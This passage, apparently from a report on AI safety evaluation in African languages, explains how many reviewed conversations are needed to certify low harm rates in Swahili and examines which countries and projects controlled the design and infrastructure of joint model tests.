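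A small team of native speakers could review enough cases to support a more modest certificate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 for each of ten harms in one language, with 95% confidence in each claim, takes 2,990 independent cases. If the cases are a random sample of ordinary conversations, the certificate might read: "In June, version 4.1 gave dangerous medical advice in at most 1% of Swahili conversations about health, as judged by two Tanzanian doctors."

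A local test can rule out frequent failures in ordinary use, and one reproducible harmful answer is enough to prove that a failure exists. The test can't put a useful limit on what a determined attacker can do, or on harms much rarer than 1 in 1,000, and its result doesn't carry over to the next version of the model. It gives even less support to the claim that a model is "safe in Swahili", because that claim doesn't specify a harm or a failure rate.

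### Who controls the test?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the government institutes. It distinguishes authority over design, which includes deciding what counts as harm, from authority over infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, money and access to models that a test needs.

Kenya's part in the joint tests shows the difference. In the ten-language test, Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis, while Singapore's built the scoring tools and ran the models. Kenya had more say in the next exercise, which tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, for fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this exercise. Kenya wrote 10 of the 158 tasks,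 on frauds such as phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute again ran and scored the tasks. One of the two LLM judges officially supported only English, and Adan and colleagues report that automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the joint tests. They found none for Canada either, so national income alone doesn't explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a different role. But the people best placed to notice that a Kiswahili score was wrong had little control over the scoring.

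Only two of the twelve African projects, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues rated only these two as highly independent. This overlap is partly a matter of definition, because the rating includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Both projects measured models' capabilities rather than their safety. SAfriSenti ran on its institutions' own hardware and some rented computing, and volunteers labelled its data, so independence need not be expensive on a small scale.

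Local control over testing matters for a certificate because each new version of a model needs a new test. All twelve projects depended on grants, free computing credits or other resources that run out. When a developer releases its next model, the local team may no longer have the money or access to repeat its work. None of the benchmarking projects documented access to a model before its release, so any warning would come after people had started using it.

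Adan and colleagues want participants in joint tests to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. They also call for funding that lasts beyond a single project. To certify behaviour in ordinary use, a local institute would also need a random sample of Kiswahili conversations and a way to check that the sample was random. The institute could define harm and recruit reviewers itself, but the sample would have to come from the company that holds the conversations.
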